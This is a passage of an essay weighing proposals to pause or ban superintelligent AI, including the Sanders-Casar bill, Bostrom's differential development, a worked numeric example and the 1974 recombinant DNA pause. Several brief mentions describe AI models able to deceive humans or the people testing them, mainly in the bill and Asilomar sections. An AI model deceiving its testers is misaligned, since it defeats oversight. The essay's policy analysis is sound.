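The actor Stephen Fry, another signatory, came close to the old moral that Asimov disliked. As Hardin quotes him, Fry called superintelligence an "unknowable" goal and said that by definition people could neither understand nor control it. If he were right, no amount of research could produce the consensus, and the prohibition would be permanent. Prince Harry sounded more like Asimov when he said that the test of progress would be "how wisely we steer".

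The most restrictive of the three proposals is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress on September 23, 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a permanent ban and a temporary pause. The ban covers any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so.

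The pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, so the bill's limit is lower than the 2023 letter's, although models have become much more capable since then. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that violators could get up to 20 years in prison, but that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

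The bill also bans systems for what they might lead to. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, quotes the bill's definition of a "precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and bars any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any of them, even inside a company. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call mentions others, such as the capacity to deceive humans.

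Asimov's line counts most against this part of the bill. A researcher studying why models deceive people needs a model that does, and a ban on possessing one would make the experiment a crime unless the researcher had an exemption. Reason notes that the sponsors themselves say today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI. So the ban might take existing models away from people trying to understand them, which the 2023 letter never proposed.

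Some people who work on AI safety support the bill anyway. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". He clearly doesn't object to research as such. He may think that avoiding the worst outcome is worth losing some experiments, which is a judgment about risk that Asimov's line can't refute.

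### Bostrom on the order of technologies

The reply has a more general form, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls differential technological development. In *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on dangers that could end human civilization or permanently cripple it, he proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

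Bostrom started from a point that opponents of a pause often make, that it would probably be impossible to permanently prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because there are too many independent powers and some would evade a ban. But people can affect how fast each technology arrives and in what order. A vaccine that comes a year before the weapon it protects against is worth much more than one that comes a year after, even though people end up with the same knowledge either way.

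Asimov compares knowledge with ignorance, while Bostrom compares two ways of reaching the same knowledge, so Asimov's line doesn't address Bostrom's advice about pace. That advice also fits Asimov's complaint that wisdom lags behind science, since slowing science is one way to close the gap.

But Bostrom's principle doesn't automatically favour a pause on AI. In the same paper he listed superintelligence among the technologies worth getting early. He thought people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help them with other threats, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. In his later book *Superintelligence* (2014), he separated "state risks", which add up for as long as people remain in some condition, from "step risks", which come with a single transition. Going slowly prolongs exposure to state risks such as an asteroid strike, but it gives people more time to prepare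 for the arrival of superintelligence, which is mostly a step risk. Anyone who applies the principle to AI has to estimate both kinds of risk, and people who accept the principle can easily reach different estimates.

### Building a system and understanding it

The reply also depends on a distinction between building an AI system and understanding it. Developers train a large model with an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers, so they can build a working system even if they don't know how it works. The 2023 letter said that not even the creators of such systems could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. Sanders said in 2026 that it was "fairly insane" that the industry didn't know where AI might go next.

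Mathematicians have drawn a similar distinction. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration of September 11, 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

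The declaration is about mathematics and doesn't propose a pause on AI. It is relevant here only because "knowledge" in Asimov's line could mean either having a machine that does something new or understanding. Every larger model adds to knowledge in the first sense, but it may add very little understanding at first, and people may even end up understanding a smaller share of what their machines do. In the 1984 chapter, Asimov was pleading for understanding, which safety researchers are also after.

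AI capabilities and safety research aren't independent if some failures appear only in new frontier models. A fair proponent of the reply would admit this and argue only that capabilities are too far ahead of safety research.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers can illustrate what "too far ahead" could mean. Suppose AI capability is 10 and people's understanding of AI is 6, so the gap is 4. Capability grows by 4 a year and understanding by 2.

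| Case | Capability after two years | Understanding after two years | Gap after two years | When the gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18 | 10 | 8 | Never |
| Pause, understanding grows by 2 a year | 10 | 10 | 0 | After two years |
| Pause, understanding grows by 0.5 a year | 10 | 7 | 3 | After eight years |
| Pause, understanding stops growing | 10 | 6 | 4 | Never |

Without a pause, people learn a lot, but the gap still doubles in two years. With a pause, the gap closes in two years if safety research continues at the same speed, and in eight if the pause slows that research to a quarter of that speed. Only a pause that also stops understanding from growing amounts to the ignorance Asimov had in mind. Even then, the gap stays at 4 instead of reaching 8, though people gain only time.

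The opponents' best argument is that a pause might slow the growth of understanding. If researchers learn mostly from new frontier models, a pause might cut the rate from 2 to 0.5 or less, and would then have to last so long that few governments would keep it up. If they can learn mostly from existing models, a two-year pause might be enough. Nobody has measured this rate, and capability and understanding don't really share a scale.

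The speeds aren't constant either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Reason reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI within research and development. If AI speeds up capability work more than safety research, the gap will widen faster than in the table, but the case for waiting weakens if safety research speeds up more.

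### The pause on recombinant DNA research

Scientists tried something like this in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA. They asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they didn't naturally have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. For experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only for careful thought beforehand, and the rest of molecular biology went on as usual.

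In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar to decide what to do next. They concluded that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk of each experiment, but that a few experiments were still too dangerous. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into detailed rules in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later as the work proved safer than many people had feared.

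The scientists waited seven months, came up with better precautions and went back to work, so they didn't choose ignorance. But they learned fairly little about the danger during those months. Much of the reassuring evidence came later, from experiments under containment. In one of them, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found it far less infectious than the virus itself. Supporters of a pause can point out that the precautions came before the experiments, and opponents can point out that people had to do the experiments to find out how dangerous they were.

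The Future of Life Institute cites Asilomar as a precedent and says that the new rules led to "huge progress in biotechnology". The progress came, but nobody knows whether it would have come without the pause. The episode does show that a short halt to selected experiments needn't ruin a field, and that scientists can end such a halt when they have said in advance what they are waiting for.

AI is different in ways that make a pause harder. Berg and his colleagues could name the experiments that worried them, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Weakened bacteria were a fairly cheap safeguard, and there is no obvious equivalent for a model that may be able to deceive the people testing it. Little money was at stake in 1974, before the first biotechnology companies had products to sell. The people who called for that pause were also leading researchers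 in the field, who would have to observe it themselves. In 2023, Emad Mostaque of the AI company Stability AI signed the institute's letter, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't.

In one respect, a pause on AI might be easier to enforce than one on recombinant DNA research. A modest laboratory could do recombinant DNA experiments, while training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips in large data centres, which are difficult to hide.

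### Practical objections

Even if supporters of a pause are right about the order of knowledge and capability, they have to deal with developers who don't take part. If labs in one country stop and others carry on, capability keeps growing worldwide. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would have the new department work with the State Department on such agreements, but the pause would start without them. President Trump told the United Nations in the same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which doesn't suggest an agreement is close.

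The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was open to a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting several years, but rejected a permanent ban by one country. The Future of Life Institute had argued in 2023 that a six-month pause was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by developing a system that may be uncontrollable. The first argument doesn't work for the Sanders-Casar pause, which would last as long as it takes to staff a government department and write its rules. The second holds only if foreign developers believe that their systems might be uncontrollable.

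A pause can also lose its benefit when it ends, because companies can keep buying chips and improving their methods while they wait, and then train a much larger model than they could have trained before. In the worked example, if capability resumes growing from 10 after a six-month pause, the gap is 2 points smaller than it would have been without the pause. If the companies instead jump straight to the capability they would have reached without the pause, that gain disappears. If the pause had also slowed the growth of understanding to 0.5 points a year, the gap would end up 0.75 points larger than without any pause.

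That is probably the most serious objection to a short pause. A limit on how fast labs may scale up afterwards would help, and the 2023 letter quotes with approval an OpenAI statement about agreeing "to limit the rate of growth of compute", meaning computing power. But such a limit would require years of regulation, which is much harder to get than a six-month pause.

Delay also does harm, even if everything else goes well. If a better model would have helped doctors find a treatment a year sooner, some patients who would have lived will die during the pause. The supporters know this. Casar said he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs" and that his bill wouldn't pause all AI, and several signatories of the 2025 Statement want better AI tools for medicine. The Statement leaves room for those tools because it covers only superintelligence. The bill leaves less room, since it would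 pause a general model trained above its limit even if doctors were the main users. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how likely a catastrophe is without it, and estimates of that differ enormously.

Finally, safety research can make AI more capable. Instruction tuning made models less toxic, but it also made them much more useful, and companies sold more of them. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted researchers to make existing systems more accurate and robust, and more accurate systems are more capable by most measures. So capability would have kept growing during their pause, though probably more slowly.

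This makes it hard to write a law that stops capability work and spares safety research. A law could instead limit computation, because regulators can measure the size of a training run without asking what it is for. But that limit would stop a very large run meant purely for safety research and allow any number of smaller runs that make models more capable.
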